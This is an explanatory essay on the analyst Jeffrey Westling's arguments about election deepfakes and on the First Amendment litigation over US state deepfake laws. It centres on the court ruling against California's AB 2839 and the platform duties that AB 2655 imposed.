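# Jeffrey Westling on election deepfake laws and free speech

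## Westling's writing on deepfakes and the free speech rules behind the dispute

A deepfake is realistic video, audio or imagery made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Since 2019, more than half of US states have passed laws against deceptive deepfakes about candidates or elections. Opponents have challenged several of these laws under the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and some challenges have succeeded. Jeffrey Westling, a technology policy analyst, has written about deepfakes since 2018. He argues that the public will adapt to them much as it adapted to photo editing, and that lawmakers who rush to regulate the technology risk suppressing legitimate speech.

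Westling earned his law degree at the University of Colorado, then worked as a legal fellow at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. He moved to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and later became director of technology and innovation policy at the American Action Forum (AAF), a policy institute also in Washington. He is now a senior scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics, where his listed focus is telecommunications, especially broadband deployment and radio spectrum management. Deepfakes have mostly been a side topic for him, though the AAF listed them among his conference topics. Eight of the nine pieces below date from a fifteen-month period.

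- October 23, 2018, in the news outlet Morning Consult: in *Can BuzzFeed Save Us From Deep Fakes?* Westling predicts a market for journalists who debunk fake videos, and warns that early regulation could stop such services from developing.
- January 30, 2019, on the technology blog Techdirt: *Deep Fakes: Let's Not Go Off The Deep End* compares the alarm over deepfakes with the alarm over Photoshop in 1990.
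- February 28, 2019, also on Techdirt: *Deception & Trust* deals with the psychology of belief, and with why a fake's realism may matter less than who shares it.
- March 2019, with Charles Duan, then R Street's technology director: the two-page *R Sheet on Deep Fakes* (R Street Institute, 2019) advises lawmakers to pursue the person who makes and shares a harmful fake, and to leave the liability of platforms alone.
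- June 3, 2019, in Morning Consult: *Fool Me Once … You Can't Get Fooled Again*, which Westling cited ten days later for the point that crude fakes prepare the public for better ones.
- June 13, 2019, a statement to the House intelligence committee: Westling (2019), in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes*, brings the earlier arguments together and asks Congress to educate the public.
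- September 21, 2019, a paper for TPRC, a research conference on communications policy: Westling's *Are Deep Fakes a Shallow Concern?* (2019) asks how society will react to deepfakes and whether Congress needs to change the law on platform liability.
- January 8, 2020, a letter to a House consumer protection subcommittee: Westling (2020) submits the conference paper and grants that Congress "may indeed have a role to play" in limiting actual harms.
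- September 17, 2024, comments to the FCC: Westling (2024), in *Comments on Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements*, responds to a proposed federal rule on AI labels in political ads.

Searches turn up no article or op-ed by Westling on state election deepfake laws, including those California passed in 2024. He has written about the harm deepfakes do, platform liability and one federal labeling proposal. His FCC comments happen to be dated the day the Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced the signing of AB 2839, one of the most contested state laws, but he does not mention it in them. His AAF biography refers to written testimony before state legislatures but does not give the subjects.

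Westling comes closest to discussing the state laws in his 2019 House statement, where he warned that overbroad legislation against manipulated photographs could have punished borderline content and pushed platforms to remove lawful posts for fear of liability. He urged Congress not to treat deepfakes as a reason for overbroad regulation either, particularly of platforms. This was policy advice, and he cites no First Amendment case for it. The constitutional argument against the state laws comes from judges, litigants and other scholars. Some writers on AI and elections do draw on his work. In testimony on the subject, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted his view that social norms will continue to sustain trust in video.

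### Bans, labels and platform duties

Federal legislation on political deepfakes is "essentially nonexistent", as Axios reported in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), so the rules differ from state to state. *Election Integrity and the First Amendment*, a law review note, put the number of states with such laws at four in late 2023. The media law scholars Stewart and Littau counted 20 in *The Right to Lie with AI?* (2026), but that figure is now out of date, and Maryland became the thirtieth state in May 2026. Courts have overturned laws in California and Hawaii, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, so not all thirty laws are in force as written.

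The bluntest laws are bans, such as the Texas law that makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. California's AB 2839 instead lets candidates, elected officials and election officials sue to stop the distribution of "materially deceptive content", the state's term for altered media that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person.

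Label laws let the speaker publish a deepfake if it carries a disclosure. New York has such a rule, and Axios reported that state Democrats recently asked election officials to investigate an AI-generated ad from a Republican campaign for governor because it allegedly lacked the required label. The Republican answered that the ad was satire. In practice, bans and label laws overlap, because a statute that forbids only unlabeled deepfakes lets the speaker comply by adding a label.

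California's AB 2655 is the leading example of a platform duty, which falls on the company that hosts the material. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarized it, the bill required large online platforms to use the best available tools to detect materially deceptive content about elections, and to block that content if they knew or should have known that it met the statute's conditions. Those conditions included a time window that opened 120 days before an election.

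Penalties range from small fines to felony charges and jail, the Wiley lawyers note. Most states exempt satire, parody and genuine news reporting, but broadcasters often have to add a disclaimer when they suspect a clip is AI-generated.

### How courts test a law that restricts speech

Judges first ask whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A law that bans fake videos of candidates but allows fake videos of film stars is content-based, because an official must check what a video depicts to know whether the law applies. A nighttime limit on loudspeaker volume is not content-based, because it applies regardless of what is said.

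A content-based law normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group that Ballotpedia quotes in *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019–Present*, applies the same standard to AI, saying that a regulation "must restrict as little expression as is necessary" to achieve its purpose. Few laws survive this test. The Free Speech Center, which publishes a reference work on the First Amendment, cites one that did. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. Hardly anyone denies that honest elections are a compelling interest, so the dispute over election deepfake laws is about whether a label, a defamation lawsuit or a prompt correction would protect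 elections with less damage to speech.

A law is overbroad, in the legal sense, if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech it may lawfully forbid. A ban on every altered image of a candidate, for example, would cover both a forged video of a bribe and an AI cartoon of the candidate dressed as a clown. The overbreadth doctrine is unusually favorable to challengers because a court can strike down the whole law even if the state could lawfully have punished the person suing. Westling uses "overbroad" in the looser, everyday sense of a law that does more harm than it needs to.

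A law can also fail for vagueness, when people cannot tell what it forbids. If a statute bans "misleading" videos and exempts "satire" but defines neither word, a comedian has to guess whether a sketch is legal. Kristian Stout, a colleague of Westling's, made this complaint about Minnesota's law in remarks reproduced in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Minnesota's Deepfake Crackdown Foreshadows Legal Clashes*. He said the line between exempt parody and illegal deception "is impossible to draw in advance", so speakers will censor themselves. The New York dispute suggests that this is a practical problem, although a campaign accused of deception has good reason to claim satire.

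Compelled disclosure is a legal requirement to attach a statement to one's own speech, such as printing "this image was generated by AI" across a campaign advertisement. The First Amendment limits what the state can make people say as well as what it can stop them from saying. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. But in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court upheld a requirement that political ads name their sponsor. A deepfake label falls somewhere between these cases, and whether requiring one is constitutional depends largely on how large the label must be and how much lawful speech must carry it.

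Under the counterspeech doctrine, the answer to false speech is true speech, not a legal ban. When a slowed-down video made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seem drunk in May 2019, *The Washington Post* exposed the trick. *Election Integrity and the First Amendment* recounts that the CNPA, a trade association of California news publishers, cited this episode in the debate over the state's first deepfake bill. Westling used the same video in his House statement a few weeks after it appeared. His claim that society adapts through journalism and public awareness is close to a sociological version of the counterspeech doctrine. Both depend on having time for a correction to reach people, which is one reason so many of the state laws apply only in the last weeks or months before a vote.

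### *United States v. Alvarez* and the protection of lies

Free speech rules can protect even a deliberate falsehood, largely because of *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Stewart and Littau derive strong protection for false political speech from that case. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, said at a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about having received a military decoration, whatever the purpose of the lie.

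The Supreme Court struck the act down by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, refused to recognize a general exception to the First Amendment for false statements. The government can punish speech for its content only in a few categories with a long history, and falsehood by itself has never been one of them. The categories that do cover lies involve something more than the lie. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and a public official who sues must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Fraud requires a lie used to get money or some other benefit from a person who relies on it. Perjury is punishable because it corrupts a court's proceedings. Alvarez's boast did none of these things. Kennedy wrote that "the remedy for speech that is false is speech that is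 true," and he thought that public ridicule and an online database of medal winners would deal with such liars well enough.

Under this rule, similar-looking deepfakes can have different legal consequences. A candidate can sue over a fabricated video of herself taking a bribe if she can prove the elements of defamation. Prosecutors can charge someone who clones her voice to collect donations and keeps the money. A fake clip in which she endorses an unpopular but respectable tax plan is harder to take legal action against, because it may not defame her and it defrauds no one. Election deepfake laws target clips like this, which might still lose her votes.

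*Alvarez* does not settle whether states may fill the gap with deepfake laws. Kennedy wrote for only four of the nine justices. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed that the act was invalid but applied a more lenient test, which weighs the harm a law does to speech against the good it achieves. Breyer recognized that political lies can do more damage than barroom boasts, but that prosecutors are also more likely to choose their targets for partisan reasons. Kennedy accepted laws against impersonating government officials. A defender of deepfake laws can argue from these passages that a forged recording is closer to impersonation than to bragging, because it puts words into a real person's mouth. This argument has some force when the forgery is convincing but very little when it is an obvious parody.

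### Section 230

Laws that impose duties on platforms face a separate obstacle in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. If a user uploads a defamatory deepfake of a senator to Facebook, the senator can sue the user but generally not Facebook. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state law, so a state that penalizes a platform for hosting a deepfake has to explain why the statute does not block the penalty.

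Westling explained the reasoning behind Section 230's liability shield in *The EARN IT Act Creates A New Moderator's Dilemma*, an April 2020 essay against a Senate bill on child sexual abuse material. Before 1996, he wrote, platforms were liable only for unlawful content they knew about, so a small company that could not afford lawsuits was safest if it did not moderate at all. Section 230 removed that incentive. The Senate bill would have exposed platforms to suits for recklessness, and Westling expected mid-sized companies to respond by deleting lawful posts and some small ones by banning user content altogether. In the R Street Institute brief, he and Duan had similarly predicted that more liability for deepfakes would lead some platforms to stop exercising editorial judgment and others to remove too much. The same objection could be made to the "should have known" standard in California's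 AB 2655, though Westling has not made it himself.

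## Does the danger of deepfakes justify a special law?

Westling thinks the danger of deepfakes does not justify a special law, and his reasons have barely changed since 2019. He gave them most fully in a statement he submitted to the House intelligence committee that June. He argued that society adapted to photo editing without major legislation. He also argued that people believe a video largely because of who shared it and what they already think, and much less because it looks real, so crude fakes can do the same damage as sophisticated ones. He concluded that Congress should leave the technology alone and help the public get used to it faster.

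### The Photoshop comparison

In 1990, the year Adobe released Photoshop, Newsweek ran an article called "When Photographs Lie". Its writer predicted that China's leaders, who had tried to stop photographers from exposing their lies about the Beijing massacre, would not worry about photographers in future. In his January 2019 Techdirt essay *Deep Fakes*, Westling pointed out that this collapse of trust in photographs never happened, and tried to explain why.

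His explanation is that people learned about photo editing from its failures and scandals. Readers laughed at careless edits that left models with an extra hand. In June 1994 Time ran a drastically darkened version of O.J. Simpson's mugshot on its cover. Newsweek ran the same picture unaltered, so shoppers could compare the two on the rack, and the outcry taught many people what editing software could do. Publishers adopted codes of ethics to protect their reputations. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times fired a photographer who had merged two pictures from the Iraq War into one. Viewers also learned to ask where a picture came from.

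Westling expected the same of video, and his main evidence was the slowed Pelosi clip. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told PolitiFact in *After doctored Pelosi video goes viral* that the manipulation was low-tech, though the clip's maker had probably adjusted the audio too. Facebook users shared it millions of times, by Westling's account, but millions of people then learned from the press coverage that video can mislead.

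This argument rests on one precedent, which Westling admits is imperfect. In the 2018 BuzzFeed essay, which the R Street Institute also published, he conceded that "the same chain of events is unlikely" to solve the deepfake problem. A few months later he noted that anyone with a smartphone can make a deepfake and that the internet spreads it much faster than anything could spread in 1990. He also quoted Fred Ritchin, a former picture editor of The New York Times Magazine, who thinks photo editing did erode trust in photography.

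In 2018, someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Westling cites the case as a success for debunking because the fake drew about 5,000 likes and shares before it was debunked, while one tweet exposing it drew over 350,000. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) open *Deep Fakes* with the same picture but are much less optimistic. They think the correction worked as well as it did because the genuine image was already circulating, the national press was paying attention and the fakes were poor. Many people still believed the fakes. Their reading is more useful for judging elections, since those conditions might not hold for a future fake.

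### Trust, prior beliefs and crude fakes

The second half of Westling's case comes from psychology. He argues that people online treat whoever shared a post as its source and trust it as far as they trust that person. He also argues that they accept what fits their existing views. Many Trump supporters insisted that a photograph of the 2017 inauguration showed a fuller crowd than it did, although a side-by-side comparison was available. Conversely, Westling wrote in the 2024 FCC comments that a Trump supporter would probably not believe a video of Trump calling for more open immigration, however realistic it looked.

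He adds that people are easy to deceive. He told the House committee that in one study almost 30 percent of subjects "remembered" an event that researchers had invented and only described to them. That was seven of the 24 people in psychologist Elizabeth Loftus's "lost in the mall" experiment. Loftus gave them written accounts of childhood events, all but one of them true. The result shows that text can be enough to plant a false memory. But Loftus did not test video, so the result cannot show that video adds nothing, and a childhood memory is very different from an opinion about a candidate.

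The two halves of Westling's argument are also in some tension. If people believe what suits them, teaching them about editing software will not help much. Westling partly concedes this, saying education works "to the extent that people desire the truth".

The argument matters for free speech law because a state defending a content-based law under strict scrutiny has to identify a real problem that the law would solve. A harm that every other political lie also causes is a poor reason to single out deepfakes. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state's expert had found small effects on aggression and admitted that television violence had about the same effect, yet California restricted only the games. If Westling is right about crude fakes, a law aimed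 only at AI is open to the same objection. The objection is much weaker if a deepfake can do something that a slowed video or a false caption cannot.

### What researchers found in the 2024 elections

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, covers the evidence from the 2023 and 2024 elections. Much of this evidence comes from researchers or fact-checkers who took a body of viral or misleading content and counted how much of it involved AI.

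| Place | Sample | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral messages, from a set of 2 million on WhatsApp | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| United States | Election misinformation in the News Literacy Project's collection | About 6% |
| Worldwide | Fact-checked election misinformation on Meta's platforms | Under 1% |
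| Worldwide | 1,695 fact-checks by the organization Logically Facts | 1.35% |

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 UK general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. Another analysis, which bears on Westling's point about crude fakes, examined AI uses that WIRED magazine had collected from elections around the world. It found that half of the uses were not deceptive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to reproduce without AI.

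Low counts do not prove low impact, since a single fake could matter if it reached the right people. Simon and Altay therefore rely on older research into campaign persuasion. One team pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Another removed political ads from users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on how users rated the candidates. These results make it unlikely that an average deepfake moves many votes. They are weaker evidence about an exceptional one, such as a forged confession, because it would attract news coverage and the experiments tested only ordinary campaigning.

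Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones, and they want much better data. They were already skeptical before the 2024 votes. Westling's FCC comments cite an earlier article by Simon, so his work and theirs are not entirely independent, though most of the counts come from other groups.

### The 2026 midterms

The experience of 2024 was reassuring largely because deepfakes were rare, but by October 2026 they were no longer rare in American campaigns. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material, most of which did not disclose it to voters. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quoted The New York Times, which attributed more than 80 percent of the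 ads to Republican campaigns or allied committees. The details Solender (2026) highlighted in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* included defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

A count of ads with AI-generated material probably includes some that would fool nobody. Axios noted that cartoonish AI ads for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, worked more like memes than deepfakes.

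After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had not changed voters' minds. James Talarico, a Texas Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his Senate race. Republicans, whose side had produced most of the ads, lost heavily.

That fits what Westling predicted, but it is weak evidence. Nobody can know how the Texas race would have gone without the deepfakes, and an ad can lose a candidate votes without changing the result. Republican strategists also told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Still, the midterms are evidence against the fear that a flood of deepfakes would be enough to decide elections. Westling's case now depends less on deepfakes being rare and more on voters being hard to persuade.

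### Which of the 2019 premises have aged

Westling's most dated claim is that fakes are easy to spot. He told Congress that many had glaring mistakes "obvious to the naked eye", and his argument depended on this because he expected bad fakes to teach the public about good ones. Holman (2025), in *The Nature and Risks of AI-Generated Deepfakes in Political Communications*, describes AI content as often indistinguishable from actual events. The media commentator Dan Kennedy had long cited the same Pelosi video as a reason to be skeptical of the threat, but warned in Media Nation's *Remember that 'drunk Pelosi' video?* that "the deepfakes are getting better". Westling partly anticipated this, opening his House statement by saying that AI could already produce material "almost indistinguishable from authentic content".

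The public did become aware of deepfakes, as Westling expected. In an eight-country survey that Simon and Altay cite, 84 percent of respondents said they worried about AI-made fakes. But awareness may not make fakes harmless. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment in which more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands watched either a genuine political address or a manipulated one. In the American fake, Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. The fakes hurt the politicians' reputations even among viewers who realized they were fake. Westling had allowed for something like this in his February 2019 essay, writing that false content can reinforce existing beliefs even in people who know it is a parody. But his argument depends on whether a written smear would have hurt Pelosi just as much,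 and the experiment only compared a fake speech with a real one.

He also relied on newspapers and broadcasters to check videos before showing them. In 2026, campaigns and their allies made the fakes themselves and bought the airtime, and a newsroom's code of ethics does not govern a campaign's ads. Other intermediaries have taken on some of the checking. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) described Factchequeado, a fact-checking network for Latino voters that runs a WhatsApp chatbot where people can submit suspicious posts. This is the kind of adaptation Westling had in mind, although it only helps people who already have doubts.

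### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron argue that the mere existence of deepfakes lets a politician caught on a genuine recording plausibly dismiss it as a fake. They call this the liar's dividend, and they argue that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". This counts directly against Westling's remedy, because teaching voters how good fakes are makes them warier of forgeries but also readier to doubt real evidence.

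Westling saw the problem in January 2019, when he suggested that deniability might be even worse than deception, but he answered only that society would probably adapt, as it had before. The abstract of *Are Deep Fakes a Shallow Concern?* goes slightly further and predicts that people will develop "proxy mechanisms" for judging video, meaning indirect signs of reliability, and so avoid both believing everything and dismissing everything. The Photoshop story supports his case here more than he seems to notice. Newsweek's 1990 prediction about China's leaders described the liar's dividend without using the term, yet photographs still embarrass governments. In his texts, Westling does not answer the specific charge that education makes the problem worse.

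Simon and Altay found limited support for the idea that politicians can gain by calling real recordings fake, and no systematic research showing that the tactic succeeds widely. They also describe a small German experiment in which seeing one deepfake lowered people's trust in all types of media, even after the researchers told them it was fake, but nobody checked whether the effect lasted. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, governments and politicians from Myanmar to Spain have disputed damaging recordings, though such claims have failed in court. Voters, however, generally can't call witnesses or take their time as courts can.

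Even at its strongest, the liar's dividend is an awkward argument for election deepfake laws. These laws target people who publish fakes, not candidates who dismiss real recordings as fake, and after *Alvarez* a state would struggle to punish that lie. At best, a law might make fakes rare enough that such a denial would sound implausible.

### A different kind of risk, and the problem of local races

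Goldberg (2025), in *States Legislating Against Digital Deception*, argues that deepfakes pose a different kind of risk and that states therefore need new laws. Goldberg compared the concerns legislators raised in 25 committee hearings on deepfake bills in ten states with the aims of older election laws. The older laws mostly deal with voter intimidation, conspiracies against civil rights, robocalls and fraudulent fundraising, while the legislators talked about election security, candidates' reputations and whether voters could get true information.

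Goldberg and Westling could both be right, because Goldberg compares deepfakes with the risks that older statutes cover, while Westling compares them with Photoshop and slowed-down video. The gap that Goldberg finds would also let through a crude fake, so it supports a law against faking a candidate's words by any method at least as well as it supports a law against AI fakes. The hearings are evidence of what legislators feared, but not of how deepfakes affected voters.

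Goldberg's point about local elections is harder for Westling to answer. Voters in these races often know little about the candidates, and the local newspaper that might have exposed a fake may have closed. Deepfakes could therefore do the most damage where they are least likely to be exposed. The Washington Post will investigate a video of the Speaker of the House, but probably not one of a school board candidate. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have a stronger effect where little other information circulates, and the studies they review mostly concern national elections. Westling granted in 2019 that debunking may work less well as fewer people rely on traditional news. He put his hope in independent fact-checkers, but his texts do not cover races too small to interest them.

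### Fakes released too late to answer

Chesney and Citron call short periods in which people make irreversible decisions "decisional chokepoints." A well-timed fake appears early enough before a vote to spread but too late for the victim to debunk it. They describe a near miss in France in 2017, when Russian operatives released stolen and doctored documents to damage Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign. The operation failed partly because it left Macron's team and the press time to expose its flaws.

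Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election came closer to the feared case of a deepfake changing the result. Two days before the vote, a fake audio clip that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay think distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling more likely explain the outcome. They call the clip's effect unclear, and it probably cannot be determined now.

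Westling raised the same possibility in January 2019, giving the example of a fake bribe video released right before an election, and again offered only his general prediction that society adapts. He came closest to answering it in an April 2020 essay about the death of the mathematician John Horton Conway. The news broke on Twitter without a source, and most users believed it. Some then began to suspect a hoax, but the news was true. Westling advised people to wait for verification and to challenge doubtful posts in the comments, which he thought could keep a false story to 1,000 readers instead of a million. The advice is sensible in an ordinary week, but right before an election, verification may come too late for voters to use it.

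A deepfake released just before an election is the best argument for a special law, particularly in a small race, but it supports a narrower law than many states have passed. Only four of the ten states Goldberg studied limited their laws to a period before an election, ranging from 30 days in Texas to 90 in Michigan. A candidate smeared three months before the vote usually has time to respond. Even a narrow law might not work fast enough. Goldberg warns that some states require more evidence for an emergency court order than a candidate could gather in time. A prosecution after the election might deter future forgers, but it would not change the result.

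## California's laws in court: overbreadth, vagueness and platform duties

In 2019, Westling warned that overbroad laws could punish borderline content and push platforms to remove lawful posts. Two laws that California passed in 2024 raised both concerns. AB 2839 applied to people who share deceptive election content, and AB 2655 to the platforms that host it. John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, ruled against both laws in August 2025, for different reasons.

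The R Street Institute, Westling's former employer, criticized both laws soon after the governor signed them. *New California 'deep-fake' laws threaten political speech* (2024), an unsigned article the institute published after Westling had left, predicted that speakers would censor themselves to avoid lawsuits under AB 2839. It also predicted that AB 2655 would generate so many complaints that platforms would remove posts to be safe.

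### What the two laws required

AB 2839 took effect as soon as Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 17, 2024. It prohibited any person, committee or other entity from knowingly distributing an election communication with materially deceptive content about a candidate, an elected official, an elections official or voting equipment. Content about a candidate broke the law only if it was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and content about the other subjects only if it was reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the election result. The ban began 120 days before an election and ended on election day, or 60 days afterwards for content about elections officials and voting equipment.

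Candidates, elections officials and anyone who received the content could sue. A recipient could claim damages and lawyers' fees, even from someone who had only republished it. Candidates could post deepfakes of themselves if they labeled them, and satirists could post parody with a notice that it "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody".

*Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) goes through AB 2655 clause by clause. The brief is by Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group that represents Rumble, a video platform, and The Babylon Bee, a satire site. AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to let Californians report deceptive content and to answer each report within 36 hours. If the reported content met the statute's conditions, and the platform knew this or recklessly disregarded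 it, the platform had to remove the content within 72 hours and then find and remove any copies.

The removal duty applied during the same 120 days before an election. Platforms had to label, rather than remove, some advertisements and any content posted before that period. Candidates, officials and government lawyers could ask a court to order compliance but could not claim damages. AB 2655 exempted satire and parody without requiring a label, though it defined neither word.

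The recklessness standard is easier on platforms than the "should have known" test that the Senate Judiciary Committee described while the bill was pending. But the Senate bill that Westling opposed in 2020 also used a recklessness standard.

### The Harris parody under AB 2839

Christopher Kohls makes political satire under the name "Mr Reagan". On July 26, 2024, he posted a mock campaign ad with the word "parody" in its title. In it, an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice explains why she should be president and calls her "the ultimate diversity hire" and a "deep state puppet". Elon Musk reposted the video the same day, and it gained more than 100 million views. Two days later, Newsom wrote that it "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks.

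| What AB 2839 required | The Harris video |
|---|---|
| Someone knowingly distributes an election communication | Yes. Kohls posted a mock campaign ad, and anyone who reposted it also distributed it |
| The distribution falls within the time window | Kohls posted it 102 days before the vote, but the law did not exist until September, so only later sharing could break it |
| The content shows a candidate saying something she did not say | Yes |
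| The content would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person | Disputed |
| The content is reasonably likely to harm her reputation or electoral prospects | Probably, though it depends on the viewer |
| The speaker knows the content is false, or recklessly disregards the truth | Yes |
| The content lacks the official parody label | Yes. "Parody" in the title did not satisfy the rules on wording and size |

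The knowledge requirement protects people who share a fake believing it is real, but not parodists, who know the recording is false. Kohls's best defense was therefore that no reasonable person would believe the video, since candidates do not call themselves incompetent.

In 2024 California's lawyers told the court that a voter could have concluded that the Harris video was real, but in 2025 they argued that parody does not purport to be an authentic record, so the law did not cover the plaintiffs' work. When asked at the hearing whether the Harris video broke the law, the state's lawyer took no position.

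Mendez decided that the law covered the video because the cloned voice sounded authentic and the statute did not require that anyone be fooled. This reading is debatable, since a realistic voice does not make a recording believable and the definition depended on how the content would appear to a reasonable person. A narrower reading would have excluded most obvious parody. But California itself had offered the broader reading, and a satirist deciding whether to post a video has to plan for the reading under which he could be sued.

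### The judgment against AB 2839

Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the nonprofit law firm that represents him. Rob Bonta is California's attorney general. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, the state defended AB 2839 as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). On October 2, 2024, a month before the presidential election, Mendez blocked most of the law with a preliminary injunction, Legal Newsline reported. He left in place only a disclosure rule for audio-only content, and California did not appeal.

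The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who shares political satire, later joined the case. On August 29, 2025, Mendez ruled for all three plaintiffs. He explained his reasoning in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied at a minimum. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes. He cited the fake Joe Biden robocalls that told New Hampshire voters in 2024 not to go to the polls, and testimony from the state's expert that political deepfakes can change how people vote and whether they trust the result. His ruling against AB 2839 therefore did not depend on whether deepfakes are harmful, the question Westling has focused on most.

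The law failed because it was not the least restrictive means of serving that interest. Mendez pointed out that people whose reputations suffer from a deepfake can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. California could also have written a narrower law, for example one limited to lies about when and where to vote, or to false speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting. It could have allowed only harmed candidates to sue, or paid for public education about AI, which is close to what Westling asked of Congress in 2019. Because the state had not shown that these alternatives would fail, it could not resort to a ban.

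Mendez's analysis is weakest on timing. The state's expert testified that political deepfakes stick in the memory and spread too quickly for governments to counteract. Mendez replied with the plaintiffs' evidence that platforms already use tools such as Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to misleading posts. That evidence shows that corrections can work on a large scale. But if a convincing fake appeared the night before an election, a defamation suit would certainly come too late, and the evidence does not show that a correction would reach enough voters.

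California also compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud law, but Mendez found the law went further than either. Unlike defamation law, it prohibited content that was merely likely to cause harm, counted harm to "electoral prospects" as well as to reputation, and let people who had not been injured sue. Mendez thought letting almost anyone sue created a real risk of malicious lawsuits. This objection is strong in an election because every candidate has opponents with a motive to sue.

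AB 2839 also covered lies that nobody had relied on or been injured by, which would not be fraud. The state answered that deceiving voters to change their votes is a real harm. Mendez replied that an intent to deceive is not enough under *Alvarez*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California, suggested laws against impersonating officials as a closer comparison, but conceded that AB 2839 covered more speech than those laws do.

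Mendez also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed fakes that flattered one. California had argued that the court should uphold the law if its lawful uses outweighed its unlawful ones. Mendez answered that he did not need to compare them, because a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time the state applies it. He added that the unlawful uses would regularly outweigh the lawful ones. His main ground was therefore not overbreadth in the strict legal sense, although his complaint that the law swept in protected speech is very close to Westling's everyday use of the word. The viewpoint reasoning may also rule out too much, since defamation law punishes only damaging falsehoods too, and courts do not reject it for that reason.

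#### The parody label and vagueness

California described the parody label as a safe harbor, comparable to disclosures required by campaign finance law. Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the label compelled satirists to add the state's words to a creative work. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The label would often have filled the whole screen under the size rules.

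The state then offered to drop the font-size requirement. Mendez still rejected the labeling rule because, on its own, it would single out parody and leave more deceptive content unlabeled. He also struck down the audio rule he had left in place in 2024, for a similar reason: it applied only to candidates who portray themselves.

Mendez objected that the phrase "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate" was vague. He gave the example of a satirical AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might please the candidate's supporters and alienate other voters, so nobody could say in advance whether it would help or harm the campaign. The state's failure to take a position on the Harris video also counted against it. If the state's own lawyer could not say whether the most famous example was illegal, an ordinary speaker had little chance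 of knowing what the law prohibited. The vagueness argument is more convincing for "electoral prospects" than for "reputation", since juries in defamation cases routinely decide whether a statement harmed someone's reputation.

The injunction protects only the three plaintiffs. If California or a private party sued someone else under AB 2839, the defendant could cite Mendez's reasoning, but other judges would not have to follow it.

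### AB 2655 and Section 230

California's legislators knew that Section 230 was a problem for AB 2655. The first version of the bill, in February 2024, disclaimed any effect on platforms' Section 230 rights, but legislators deleted that language the following month. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that the bill would probably be challenged under Section 230.

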